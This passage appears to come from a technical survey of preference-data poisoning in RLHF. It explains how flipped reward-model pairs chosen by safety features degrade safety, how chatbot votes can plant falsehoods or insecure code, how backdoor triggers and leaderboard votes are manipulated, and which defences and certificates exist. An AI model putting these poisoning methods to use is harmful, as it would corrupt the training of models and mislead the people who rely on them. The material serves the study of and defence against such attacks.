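For the most precise attack, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They found 32 features related to safety and reversed the pairs in which the preferred response looked much safer than the rejected one. The table gives results for a 1-billion-parameter reward model. Each score is the percentage of test pairs in which the model rated the better response higher.

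| How Shi and colleagues chose the pairs | Safety, 0.5% reversed | Safety, 5% reversed | Chat, 5% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs reversed | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the gap in reward | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By safety features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing 5% of the pairs at random left the safety score unchanged, but reversing about 510 well-chosen pairs lowered it by nine points. Choosing pairs by safety features lowered the safety score without harming the chat score. Choosing them by the gap in reward also damaged safety, but it ruined the chat score, which a developer would probably notice. A model with 3 billion parameters followed the same pattern, with its safety score falling from 94.9 to 86.9 when 0.5% of the pairs were reversed and to 75.1 when 5% were.

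This attack suits someone who can edit a stored dataset, because the attacker ranks every pair before reversing any. A labeller who handled a random 1% of this dataset would see only about five of the 510 most useful pairs. Shi and colleagues measured only reward models, so the effect on a policy trained with them remains unknown.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* helps to explain why the choice of pairs matters so much. It analyses DPO for a simple kind of policy, which scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. Each comparison pushes the policy's weights in some direction during training. Reversing the comparison changes that push by a fixed vector, whatever the policy's current weights. The attacker therefore needs a set F of comparisons whose changes add up to the right total:

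$$\sum_{i \in F} o_i\,\beta\,\Delta\psi_i = -g^\dagger$$

Here Δψ_i is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i, o_i is +1 or −1 depending on which one the labeller chose, and β is the DPO penalty weight. The vector g† is the gradient of the honest training loss at the policy the attacker wants. When g† is large, the honest data would pull the policy strongly away from that target.

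Randomly chosen reversals point in many directions and partly cancel out, whereas well-chosen ones line up. The paper limits the size of the features so that one reversal can contribute at most 2β, so an attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) reversals to hit the target exactly. The real number may be much higher, and some targets are impossible to hit exactly because no set of reversals adds up to the right total. Deciding whether a suitable set exists is computationally hard in general.

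### A user who can only prompt and vote

A chatbot user cannot write the model's responses, so the attack that Hillel and colleagues tested relies on variation in the model's answers to the same prompt. The user writes a prompt that makes the model about as likely to state a falsehood as the truth, then approves the falsehood whenever it appears.

A simplified calculation shows why poisoning works best when the model states the falsehood about half the time. The calculation assumes that the model states the falsehood with probability p, and that a single internal score controls p. The user can then approve the falsehood in a share p of attempts. Each approval raises the score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because there is less left to learn as p nears 1. The overall effect is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%.

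Upvoting a falsehood directly reinforces it only in response to the unusual prompt that produced it. The attack relies on the effect generalising to plain questions on the subject, which can happen because the same parameters produce those answers too. A thumbs-up also does not show whether the rater approved of the claim or of the model following odd instructions.

Hillel and colleagues tested the attack mainly on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained with KTO. A typical training set had 2,000 records, of which 200 were poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that stood in for ordinary users' votes. In one test, the poisoned records promoted the claim that an invented African animal called a wag exists.

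After training, the researchers asked the model, without the unusual prompt, to choose between a true and a false statement. It chose the false statement about invented animals 51% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. When the attack prompts had also contained the plain question, the figure was 65%. The model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, stayed at around 60%.

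A model guessing between two options would choose the false statement about half the time, so the 51% result shows only that the model had stopped reliably rejecting the claim. The 65% result is better evidence that the model had come to favour the claim.

The researchers also promoted fake financial news, such as a sudden 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. Before the attack, the model chose false headlines 34% of the time. With 200 poisoned records among 2,000, it did so about 81% of the time. With only 100 poisoned records mixed with 10,000 clean ones, the rate was still 73%, an increase of about 39 percentage points over the rate before the attack.

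A third set of records rewarded code that skipped checking whether a website was genuine, which can let an attacker intercept data. The trained model chose the insecure code in 53% of multiple-choice tests.

### Where the voting attack fell short

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements, so its answers to open-ended questions matter more. On those questions, the attack mostly failed to spread false claims. Hillel and colleagues tested invented animals and fake news with datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 records, up to 40% of them poisoned, and the model went back to its original answers. In a preliminary test, they poisoned half of 10,000 records, a larger share of a developer's feedback than any ordinary user could expect to supply, and the model gave a poisoned answer 16% of the time.

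KTO itself can train a model to make such claims. When the researchers put the false statements directly into the training data as approved answers to plain questions, the model repeated them in 93% of open-ended answers, with only 10% of the records poisoned. The voting attack is therefore limited mainly by how well the model carries the claims over from the unusual prompt to the plain question.

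Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions with just 200 poisoned records among 2,000. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour a behaviour it already shows than to overturn its existing knowledge. Zephyr's training data presumably included plenty of code that skips the security check, but nothing about wags. If the researchers are right, ordinary votes threaten a model's habits more than its knowledge of facts.

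The attack was also much weaker under DPO. The model chose the false statement in about 11% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. It is unclear from the paper whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase. Hillel and colleagues describe these effects as comparable to those under KTO, but the multiple-choice figure is far below 51% or 65% on either reading. They tried only one dataset size with DPO, so a larger attack might have more effect. Still, the result suggests that the choice of training method could matter a great deal. Unfortunately, KTO, the more vulnerable method, is the one that can learn directly from a single thumbs-up.

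The chat logs were simulated too. A script paired prompts with responses and assigned the votes, so no one had to collect poisoned records from a live chatbot. In a separate check, GPT-5 responded to the prompts with the false statement 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr 68%, which suggests that an attacker could collect such records. The researchers did not train GPT-5 on poisoned records, and they could not test the private safeguards of commercial systems.

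Each test also involved a single training run, so the results do not show whether a false claim would survive later rounds of honest feedback, or how much more an attacker could achieve by adapting between updates.

### Whether the number or the share of false records matters

Hillel and colleagues found that success in the fake-news tests depended mainly on the number of poisoned records. If an attack needs 100 records regardless of how many there are in total, having many honest users does not protect a service. Such a service would be hard to poison if the attack instead needed 1% of the training data, because the attacker would have to supply about 10,000 records in a dataset of a million.

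The largest experiments on this question concern pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training data to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

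They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage at which developers adjust a trained model. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Reaching a success rate above 80% took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

None of these examples were ratings, and a trigger phrase is an unusually favourable target for an attacker. It hardly ever occurs in clean data, so adding more clean data provides almost no evidence against the behaviour the attacker attaches to it. When an attacker votes on a subject that honest people also rate, the honest ratings can provide evidence against the attacker's votes.

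As a toy example, suppose an attacker casts 100 votes for response a over response b, and honest users cast 900 votes for b on the same question. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to that question alone would give a 10% probability that a is preferred. With 9,900 honest votes for b, the probability falls to 1%. A million honest votes on other questions would change neither figure. If only the attacker had voted on this question, the probability would be 100%.

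The formula for reversed labels is consistent with this. The minimum number of reversals depends on how strongly the honest data oppose the attacker's target. Honest comparisons on the same subject strengthen that opposition, while comparisons on unrelated subjects add little. Hillel and colleagues explain their results similarly, suggesting that every poisoned record promotes the same target while most clean feedback concerns other things and cannot counteract it. This remains a hypothesis because they did not add honest votes that contradicted the false claims.

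If the honest data bear on the same choices as the attack, it could also explain the theoretical result by Nika and colleagues that the number of false records an attacker must add grows in proportion to the original dataset. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) draws a related distinction in a simplified model where each training sample affects just one of many separate coordinates. When samples are spread thinly, most coordinates receive no poison and a few receive a single poisoned sample. When every coordinate receives many clean and poisoned samples, random fluctuations average out, so the effect should depend on the share of poison.

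Correcting a planted behaviour also seems to take fewer examples when the examples address it directly. Souly and colleagues found that fine-tuning a Llama model on 100,000 clean examples nearly eliminated the effect of a trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the success rate of the German trigger to below 30%. The models and triggers differed, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

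Subjects that many honest users rate should therefore be the safest from manipulated ratings. An attacker has better odds with subjects that few people ask about, such as an obscure company or a rare programming task, and a large user base would not protect those much.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

The share does matter on public leaderboards. On the LMArena leaderboard, users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula. The votes are mainly for evaluating models, not training them, but they record the same kind of comparison that a labeller makes. They could affect training indirectly if a developer trains on published votes or uses the ranking to choose between versions of a model.

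Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested three ways of raising a model's rank, using a copy of over 100,000 published votes on 55 models. They did not touch the live rankings. In the first test, they added up to 10,000 strategic votes and raised some models by as many as 20 places. Many of these votes were on pairs that did not include the favoured model. Such votes help by lowering the scores of its close rivals, just as a voter can bury a strong competitor under the Borda count. Models just below a tight cluster of rivals were among the easiest to move.

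In another test, Fleisig and colleagues manipulated rankings with genuine votes, by adding votes on prompts in a language that suited the favoured model. Prompts in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd place to 18th, and as few as 500 extra votes were enough to shift some rankings. A rule that makes honest voting the best strategy would not stop this, because the votes are already honest. Chatbot users who supply training data also choose their own prompts, so they could skew that data in a similar way.

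The last method was to enter copies of models that the favoured model usually beats but its rivals beat less easily. Ten copies raised one model from 19th place to 4th. Combining copies with chosen prompts raised a model by up to 45 places.

The number of manipulated votes, prompts or entries needed for a given rise in rank grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. A gain of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 strategic votes, or 2% of the total. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so at the same rate a similar gain there could take up to 100,000. This fits the competing-evidence explanation. Every vote on a leaderboard helps set the same few dozen scores, so honest votes count against false ones even when they come from unrelated prompts.

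### Filtering and auditing votes

Researchers have tested few defences against false votes. Hillel and colleagues tested none. Fleisig and colleagues gave less weight to wins by low-ranked models, and the largest rise in rank gained by entering copies fell from 15 places to 8. But the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81, so the change made extreme manipulation harder without reducing the smaller gains.

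They also propose requiring voters to log in and checking for people whose votes always help the same model, but they did not test either measure. They acknowledge that such manipulation would remain hard to detect if someone lied only occasionally or a group shared out the votes. (One person with several accounts could create the same difficulty.)

Shi and colleagues used their safety features to clean data as well as to poison it. They removed the pairs in which the preferred response looked least safe compared with the rejected one. Removing 4% of the data raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger. Removing the same number of pairs at random had little effect.

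They ran this test on the original data, which contained ordinary labelling errors but had not been attacked. In principle the filter should also work against their own attack, since reversing a pair reverses the sign of its safety score. The pairs most useful to the attacker would therefore move from the top of the ranking to the bottom, where the filter removes them. This assumes that the developer can still identify the right features after the attack and knows that safety is the target.

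Filtering also requires choosing how much data to remove. *TraceGuard* (2026) tests a filter that estimates this amount from the data, though on multimodal training examples rather than votes. In one test, an attacker poisoned half the dataset. The filter removed half the examples and caught 92% of the poisoned ones. A comparison method, which was given the true share of poison but ranked the examples differently, also removed half but caught only 51% of the poisoned ones, about as many as random removal would have. The attack still succeeded 4% of the time after TraceGuard's filtering and 20% of the time after the comparison method's filtering.

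TraceGuard could still miss small sets of poisoned examples, or catch them only by discarding a lot of clean data. This is a serious weakness for filtering votes, where an attack may involve 100 of 10,000 records. A filter that wrongly flagged 2% of the clean records would discard about 200 honest votes to find at most 100 false ones.

Testing the finished model doesn't require identifying individual votes, but general tests can easily miss a narrow attack. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, TinyMMLU scores barely changed, and a developer would have had to ask about wags, particular financial headlines or a specific security check to catch the attack. In *SAFER*, chat scores held up while safety declined, so a separate safety test would have caught the attack.

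## Attackers who adapt between rounds, and training with guarantees against them

In the voting attack that Hillel and colleagues tested, the attacker supplied every false record before a single training run. A deployed service retrains repeatedly, so an attacker can watch how the updated policy behaves and adjust their next reports. Cursor can release a new version of its programming model every five hours, which would let an attacker check their progress several times a day. An attacker can also wait until false reports will do the most damage. Once the policy has shifted a little, honest users are reacting to the shifted policy, so their feedback may push it further in the same direction.

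### How a distortion fades or grows

A toy calculation shows the difference that repetition makes. Let θ measure how strongly a policy favours one company's products, where 0 means no bias. Each round brings one input z, and the developer moves the policy a small step towards it:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\theta + \eta z$$

With a step size η of 0.1, one false input of 1 adds 0.1 to θ. If the honest inputs that follow average 0, the bias shrinks by a tenth each round and falls to about 0.012 after 20 rounds.

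A persistent attacker can stop the bias from fading. If 5% of inputs are false, the average input is 0.05, and θ settles near that value. A smaller step size makes θ rise more slowly but does not change where it settles.

The attacker's timing also affects how high θ rises. Suppose the attacker can supply five false inputs in 100 rounds. If they space them evenly, θ never rises above about 0.11. If they supply all five in a row, θ reaches 0.41. The long-run average is the same either way, but supplying them in a row suits someone who wants to influence the policy at a particular time, such as just before an election.

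So far the honest inputs have not depended on the policy. In practice users may come to prefer what the model usually gives them, and they can only approve of responses that it offers. Suppose honest inputs average 0.8θ instead of 0. The bias then settles where

$$\theta = 0.95 \times 0.8\,\theta + 0.05 \times 1$$

which gives θ = 0.05/0.24, or about 0.21. The attacker still supplies only 5% of the inputs, but the bias is four times as large, and about three quarters of it now comes from honest users. If they echoed the policy completely, θ would eventually reach 1.

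Echoing also makes the damage last longer. If the developer bans the attacker when θ is 0.21, the bias takes about 34 rounds to halve, compared with 7 without echoing. The figure of 0.8 is only illustrative, and the real strength of the effect would vary between services and subjects.

### Corruption budgets

No training method can withstand an attacker who controls all the feedback, so every guarantee assumes a limit on the attacker. This limit, the *corruption budget*, is the number, share or total size of the changes the attacker can make.

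How the developer counts the attacker's budget matters. Suppose 100 raters judge each of 100 pairs of responses, giving 10,000 votes, and an attacker casts 500 of them. The attacker could cast five votes on every pair, or all 100 votes on each of five pairs. Both attacks fit within a budget of 5% of all votes, but only the first fits within a budget of five votes per pair.

Researchers first studied such budgets in simpler problems. In 2018 Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme designed a method for repeatedly choosing among a few options when an adversary corrupts some of the rewards. By 2024 several groups had developed RLHF methods for fixed datasets in which a small share of the preferences is corrupted or noisy. More recent work covers attackers who watch the training and respond to it.

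### A certificate against adaptive attackers

A *certificate* is a proven upper limit on the damage that any attack within the budget can do. Earlier certificates covered attackers who poison a dataset before training starts. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) extends certificates to attackers who adapt during training.

In their model, the learner updates its parameters θ after each input. Each input comes from the attacker with a fixed probability ρ, and otherwise from an unchanging distribution of honest data. The attacker sees the whole history of the parameters before choosing each false input, which can be anything within a permitted set. That set might exclude extreme values that a filter would catch. Bose and colleagues give the attacker this much information because an attacker can sometimes infer a model's hidden parameters from its outputs.

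The certificate limits the long-run average of a loss L(θ) that the attacker wants to raise, such as the model's error on a chosen set of examples. For any function λ that assigns a number to each setting of the parameters,

$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \max_{\theta,\,z_{\text{adv}}} \Big( L(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta) \Big)$$

where z_adv is the attacker's input and θ′ is the value of the parameters after the next update. In the long run, λ rises as much as it falls, so its average change is zero. Adding that change to the loss therefore leaves the average loss the same, and an average cannot exceed the largest value. Every choice of λ gives a valid limit, and the difficulty lies in finding one that gives a low limit.

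In the toy example, let the attacker's loss be θ, let ρ = 0.05 and λ(θ) = θ/η, and suppose honest inputs average 0. The expected change in λ is then 0.05z_adv − θ. Adding the loss θ leaves 0.05z_adv, which is at most 0.05 if inputs cannot exceed 1. So no adaptive strategy can keep the average bias above 0.05.

Adapting doesn't help the attacker here because they always want θ to be higher. It would help an attacker who wanted the policy to be wrong but didn't care in which direction, because they could see which way chance had moved θ and push it further that way.

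The calculation also shows two gaps in the protection. The first is that a limit on the long-run average does not rule out a short, large distortion. In this model, each input has the same 5% chance of being the attacker's, so the chance that five false inputs in a row start at any given round is about 3 in 10 million. The modeled attacker cannot save up false inputs, but a real attacker with several accounts can use them all at once.

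The model also assumes that honest data do not depend on the policy. If users echo the policy as in the toy example, the true average is 0.21, and the certificate of 0.05 is wrong. The same method can give the correct limit with λ(θ) = θ/0.024, but the developer would need to know how strongly users echo the policy.

### Tuning a reward model with the certificate

Bose and colleagues use the certificate to choose the learner's settings, mainly the step size and the strength of *regularisation*, which pulls the parameters back towards zero. In the toy example, enough regularisation to halve the bias from a steady attack would also halve the effect of honest feedback. The developer therefore has to balance accuracy against robustness, and does so by choosing the settings that minimise

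$$\text{average over related datasets of } \big(\text{loss on clean data} + \omega \times \text{certificate}\big)$$

A larger weight ω puts more emphasis on robustness. The developer uses related datasets because they do not know in advance what the honest data will look like. For example, Bose and colleagues tuned the settings for a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s on other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9. They calculated certificates for image classifiers with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and every attack they tried did less damage than the certified limit.

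They also tested the method on HelpSteer, a public dataset that scores each response from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each prompt and response into numerical features, and kept the 30 directions in which these varied most. They rescaled the scores to between −1 and 1 and trained a reward model that is a weighted sum of the features. The candidate settings were similar to those in the image tests, which covered step sizes from 0.00005 to 0.005 and regularisation strengths from 0.003 to 0.06.

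For both helpfulness and correctness, the tuned settings had lower certificates than poor settings did. Bose and colleagues plot these results without listing the values. They chose the comparison settings arbitrarily, according to a figure caption in another version of *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, which labels those settings "No Defense". The experiment therefore shows that bad settings can leave a reward model exposed, but not how much the method improves on settings a competent developer would have chosen.

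The reward model is also far simpler than the neural networks developers normally use, and the certificate does not cover a policy trained on the reward model's scores. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning from human feedback to future work. A developer who wanted protection against a narrow attack, such as one promoting a single false claim, would need to choose a loss that measures that harm, because a certificate for average helpfulness could stay low while the attack succeeded.

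### When an attacker can change a policy cheaply

Some learning problems are much easier to attack than others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies which ones let an attacker take over the policy with an amount of reward manipulation that becomes negligible as training continues.

They study *Markov decision processes*, in which a learner repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a tutoring chatbot, the state could be the conversation so far, the action the next reply and the reward the student's rating. In a *linear* Markov decision process, the expected reward and the probability of each next state are both weighted sums of d features of the state and action.

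The learner plays T episodes of H steps each. After every action, the attacker sees the true reward and can replace it with a false one. The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy π†. The problem is *attackable* if the attacker can achieve this in nearly all episodes while the total size of the changes to the rewards grows more slowly than T. If that total were √T, for instance, it would be 100 after 10,000 episodes but only 1,000 after a million.

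To find out whether a target is attackable, the attacker looks for false reward weights w̃_h to replace the true weights w_h at each step h. Write φ(s,a) for the features of action a in state s, and Q̃_h(s,a) for the total future reward that the action seems to offer under the false weights. The attacker makes the margin M as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\tilde Q_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) &\ge \tilde Q_h(s,a) + M \quad \text{for every other action } a\\
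\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot \tilde w_h &= \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot w_h\\
\lVert \tilde w_h\rVert &\le \sqrt d
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two must hold in every state the target policy can reach. The target is attackable exactly when the largest possible M is above zero.

The attacker needs false rewards that make the target action look better than every alternative by a fixed margin. These rewards must leave the target action's own reward unchanged, stay within a size limit and still be a weighted sum of the features. An attack that meets these conditions requires little total manipulation because the attacker alters rewards only when the learner chooses a different action. The proof assumes a *no-regret* learner, whose average shortfall from the best fixed policy approaches zero over time. Such a learner tries apparently worse actions less and less often, so the attacker rarely needs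 to intervene in later rounds.

A one-step example with two features, detail and friendliness, shows both outcomes. Response a has features (1, 0), response b has (0, 1), and the true weights are (0.2, 0.9). The honest rewards are therefore 0.2 for a and 0.9 for b.

- Suppose the learner can only choose between a and b, and the attacker wants it to choose a. The attacker can report a reward of 0 whenever the learner tries b, which fits the false weights (0.2, 0). Response a then leads by 0.2, so this target is attackable.
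- Now add a response c with the features (1/2, 1/2), and suppose the attacker wants the learner to choose c. Whatever the weights, the reward for c lies exactly halfway between the rewards for a and b, so it can never beat both. The largest possible margin is 0, and the target is not attackable.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also apply their condition to a two-step problem that Rangi and colleagues published in 2022 as an example of an infeasible attack. The largest margin is −0.1, which agrees with the earlier result.

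Response c is safe because the learner assumes that all rewards depend on the same two features. If the learner kept a separate score for each response, the attacker could lower the scores of a and b without affecting c. Language models can represent many more distinctions than two features allow, so they probably have much less of this protection.

"Not attackable" here also means only that, against at least one standard learner, the total manipulation an attacker needs grows in proportion to T. Someone who supplies a steady 5% of the feedback can manipulate an amount that also grows in proportion to T, so the result does not rule out their attack.

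The result can also exaggerate the danger, because the attacker in the proof can change any reward the learner receives. The operator of a corrupt rating platform might be able to do this, but an ordinary voter cannot overwrite everyone else's ratings whenever the policy departs from the target.

### Testing the condition

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tested the condition on three simulated control tasks. One was Half-Cheetah, in which a two-legged robot learns to run forwards and the attacker wants it to run backwards. These tasks are not linear, so the researchers trained a neural network to find features that made them approximately linear. Training involves chance, so the same task could produce a vulnerable set of features in one run and a robust set in another. They collected 100 sets of each kind and attacked the learner for up to 20,000 episodes.

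| Task | Learner reached the attacker's goal, vulnerable cases | Learner did not reach it, robust cases |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain-Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The condition predicted the outcome well, though about a tenth of the attacks on supposedly robust cases succeeded. The researchers measured success imperfectly, by comparing the weights of the learner's neural network with those of the target policy's network. Two networks with very different weights can behave alike, so some apparent failures may have been successes. The researchers also caution that a guarantee for the approximate linear version may not hold for the original task.

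An attacker who does not understand the problem at first can also learn about it over repeated rounds. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues designed a two-stage attack for this case. The attacker first steers the learner towards the target while estimating how the problem works, then uses those estimates to choose smaller, fixed penalties for other actions. Under fairly strong assumptions about the learner and the states it visits, the total amount of manipulation grows roughly like T^(3/4), where T is the number of episodes. Ignoring constants, that is 10% of T when T is 10,000 and about 3% when T is a million.

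### An attack on online RLHF

In *online* RLHF, the learner asks for new human comparisons while it trains. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, proposes an attack and a defence for this setting. The attack targets Preference-to-Reward (P2R), a method that other researchers introduced in 2023.

P2R turns comparisons between trajectories (sequences of states and actions) into reward scores that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use. People compare each new trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory N times, and P2R uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the share of votes for the new one into a score. It skips the comparison when earlier votes already determine the score closely enough.

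The attacker intercepts each vote and leaves it unchanged if the target policy would produce the trajectory. Otherwise, the attacker replaces it with a random vote, drawn as though the trajectory had zero value.

Yang and colleagues tested this on an 11-by-11 grid. Moving right was worth 0.8 on average and moving down only 0.2, and the attacker wanted the learner always to move down. The reference trajectory was a single move down from the centre. By the Bradley-Terry formula, honest raters would prefer a move right to the reference about 65% of the time, but the attacker's votes favoured it only 45% of the time. A move down still scored 50%, so it looked like the best choice and the learner switched to it from moving right.

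Because P2R asks people for few votes, an attacker also needs to alter only a few. The limit that Yang and colleagues prove on the number of altered votes depends on how complicated the reward function is and how accurately the learner must estimate it. It does not depend on how long the policy trains, because P2R asks fewer questions as it becomes more certain.

### Defending by exploring more

The proposed defence, Robust Preference-to-Reward (R-P2R), needs an upper limit B on the number of votes that the attacker can alter for any one trajectory. The developer does not need to know the attacker's strategy or target. If a share ō of the N votes favours a trajectory, R-P2R raises it to

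$$\bar o' = \bar o + \frac{B}{B+N}\,(1-\bar o)$$

With 1,000 votes and a budget of 100, a trajectory with 10% support rises to 18%, while one with 90% support rises only to 91%. The method gives low scores a larger boost because they might be the attacker's work. This encourages the learner to explore options it might otherwise abandon. When the budget B is 0, the defence leaves the scores unchanged and works the same way as P2R.

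The boost cannot undo an attack by itself, because it never changes the order of two trajectories that have the same number of votes. If false votes have pushed a good option below a bad one, it stays there. The guarantee also requires N to be large compared with B, so that the altered votes make up a tiny share of the total. It no longer applies if the developer sets B too low, but setting B too high may mean collecting many unnecessary comparisons.

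In the simulated test, the defended learner chose the best action 97.72% of the time under attack, the same rate as an undefended learner with no attacker. But the attack was extremely weak. With the settings that Yang and colleagues report, their formulas give about 8 trillion comparisons for each trajectory, and the attacker could alter about 5 million of them, less than one in a million. This would change an estimated reward by roughly 0.000003. The best two actions differed by 0.1, so a plain average of the votes would also have withstood the attack.

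The same arithmetic suggests that the guarantee is very conservative in this simple grid. An attacker would have to flip about 15% of the votes on moving right to make it look worse than moving down, which is far above the level that the theorem protects against.

The defence would be hard to use on ordinary chatbot ratings because it needs many independent votes on the same item. Most chatbot responses receive one vote or none, and an attacker who casts the only vote controls the result. The method suits recruited labellers better, since a developer can assign the same comparison to many of them, but even then the developer could not meet the numbers in the theorem.

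### What corruption-robust training can promise

A corruption-robust method typically guarantees that the policy will be nearly as good as one trained on honest data if the attacker stays within the budget. How close the policy can get to that standard depends on whether the budget is a fixed number of records or a fixed share. A fixed number of false votes matters less as honest votes on the same question accumulate, but if the attacker always supplies 10% of the votes, some damage remains however much data the developer collects.

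Suppose 70% of a very large number of votes favour response a over response b, and up to 10% of all the votes may be false. If every false vote went to a, support for a among honest votes is about 67%. If every false vote went to b, it is about 78%. The developer can't narrow this range by collecting more votes in the same way, but they can be confident that most honest raters prefer a. If only 52% of the votes favour a, honest support could be anywhere from about 47% to 58%, and no method can determine from the votes alone which response most honest raters prefer. Robust training can therefore protect clear preferences, but an attacker may still determine the result when the vote is close.

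The developer also has to choose the budget without observing it, because a 52% result looks the same whether the voters are honest or a tenth of them are lying. Past accuracy gives some indication of who is honest, but a patient rater can build a good reputation and exploit it later. Bose and colleagues note that differential privacy can also provide guarantees in some poisoning settings.

A corruption budget also covers only the records that the attacker falsifies. In the toy example with echoing users, the attacker's share never exceeds 5%, but once the policy has shifted, honest inputs reflect the shift and would remain even if a filter removed every false input. The developer could reduce this effect by collecting some feedback from people who have not been using the model. If these people supplied half of the honest inputs and their inputs averaged 0, the average honest input would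 fall from 0.8θ to 0.4θ, and the bias would settle near 0.08 instead of 0.21.

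## Weighting raters by their record over many rounds

A developer who retrains a policy repeatedly can learn which raters to trust if the correct answers become known after each round. The developer can compare those answers with the raters' reports and give the accurate raters more weight in the next round. Taking the median of the reports makes no use of this record, because a median counts every rater equally.

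Researchers usually judge such a method by its *regret*, which is its total loss over all T rounds minus the total loss of the best single rater in hindsight. If regret grows like √T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and the developer eventually does about as well as someone who knew the best rater from the start. If regret grows like T, the average doesn't shrink, and the developer keeps doing worse than that person however many rounds there are.

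The weights also give raters a new reason to misreport. A larger weight brings more influence, and perhaps more pay, so raters may report whatever they expect to increase their weight. Depending on how the developer scores them, this may differ from what they believe.

### Why the scoring rule matters

Suppose a rater reports the probability that response a will turn out to be correct. The developer later records the outcome as 1 or 0 and squares the difference between the report and the outcome. A rater who believes the probability is 0.8 and says so has an 80% chance of losing 0.04 and a 20% chance of losing 0.64, which gives an expected loss of 0.16. If the same rater claims to be certain, they have an 80% chance of losing nothing and a 20% chance of losing 1, so the expected loss rises to 0.20. For any belief p, report r and outcome y,

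$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r-y)^2\right] = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The rater cannot change the last term, and the first term is zero only if they report p. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if raters can expect their best score by reporting honestly.

Absolute error is not proper, because the same rater expects to lose 0.32 by reporting 0.8 but only 0.20 by reporting 1. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, show that raters who want weight will always report 0 or 1, whichever they think more likely. They also prove that with such raters, no natural weighting method can make average regret vanish if the developer measures loss by absolute error.

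Even with squared error, the developer can undermine raters' incentive to report honestly when turning losses into weights. One rule multiplies a rater's weight by 1 − η × loss, where η is the step size. Another, known as Hedge, multiplies it by e^(−η × loss). The table shows the expected weight under each rule for a rater who believes 0.8, with a starting weight of 1 and η set to 1 for illustration.

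| Report | Expected squared loss | Expected weight, linear | Expected weight, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.874 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.874 |

The honest report gives a rater the highest linear weight, but a report of 0.9 gives a higher exponential weight than the honest one. The exponential curve flattens as losses grow, so a very large loss lowers the weight less than proportionally. This makes it worthwhile for the rater to risk a large, unlikely loss in order to reduce a small, likely one.

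The incentive to misreport shrinks with the step size, and at η = 0.1 the best report is about 0.81. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) cites a proof that, under a standard form of exponential weighting, raters never gain by reporting values further than order 1/√T from their beliefs, and regret still grows only like √T. Exponential weighting is therefore not exactly truthful, but it can come close over many rounds.

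### Influence as a share of the total

*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) points out that doubling every rater's weight would leave everyone's influence unchanged. Raters who want influence should therefore care about their share of the total weight, which creates a problem even for the linear update with squared error.

Suppose three raters start with equal weights. The first thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening, and the other two will report 0%. If the event happens, the other two lose a lot of weight, so any weight the first rater keeps makes up a larger share of the total. The first rater therefore gains by reporting slightly more than 50%. With a step size of 0.5, their best report is about 53%, which raises their expected share only from 38.55% to 38.57%.

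Freeman and colleagues remove the problem by updating the shares directly. Their method, Weighted-Score Update (WSU), compares each rater's loss ℓ_i with the average loss of all raters, weighted by their shares π:

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \pi_i\Big(1 - \eta\big(\ell_i - \textstyle\sum_j \pi_j \ell_j\big)\Big)$$

In effect, all raters bet a fraction η of their influence on each question, and those who do better than average win some from those who do worse. The shares of influence always add up to 1, so the developer never has to rescale them. A rater's new share falls linearly with their own loss, so a rater who looks only one round ahead does best by reporting honestly. With K raters, the regret over T rounds is at most 2√(T ln K).

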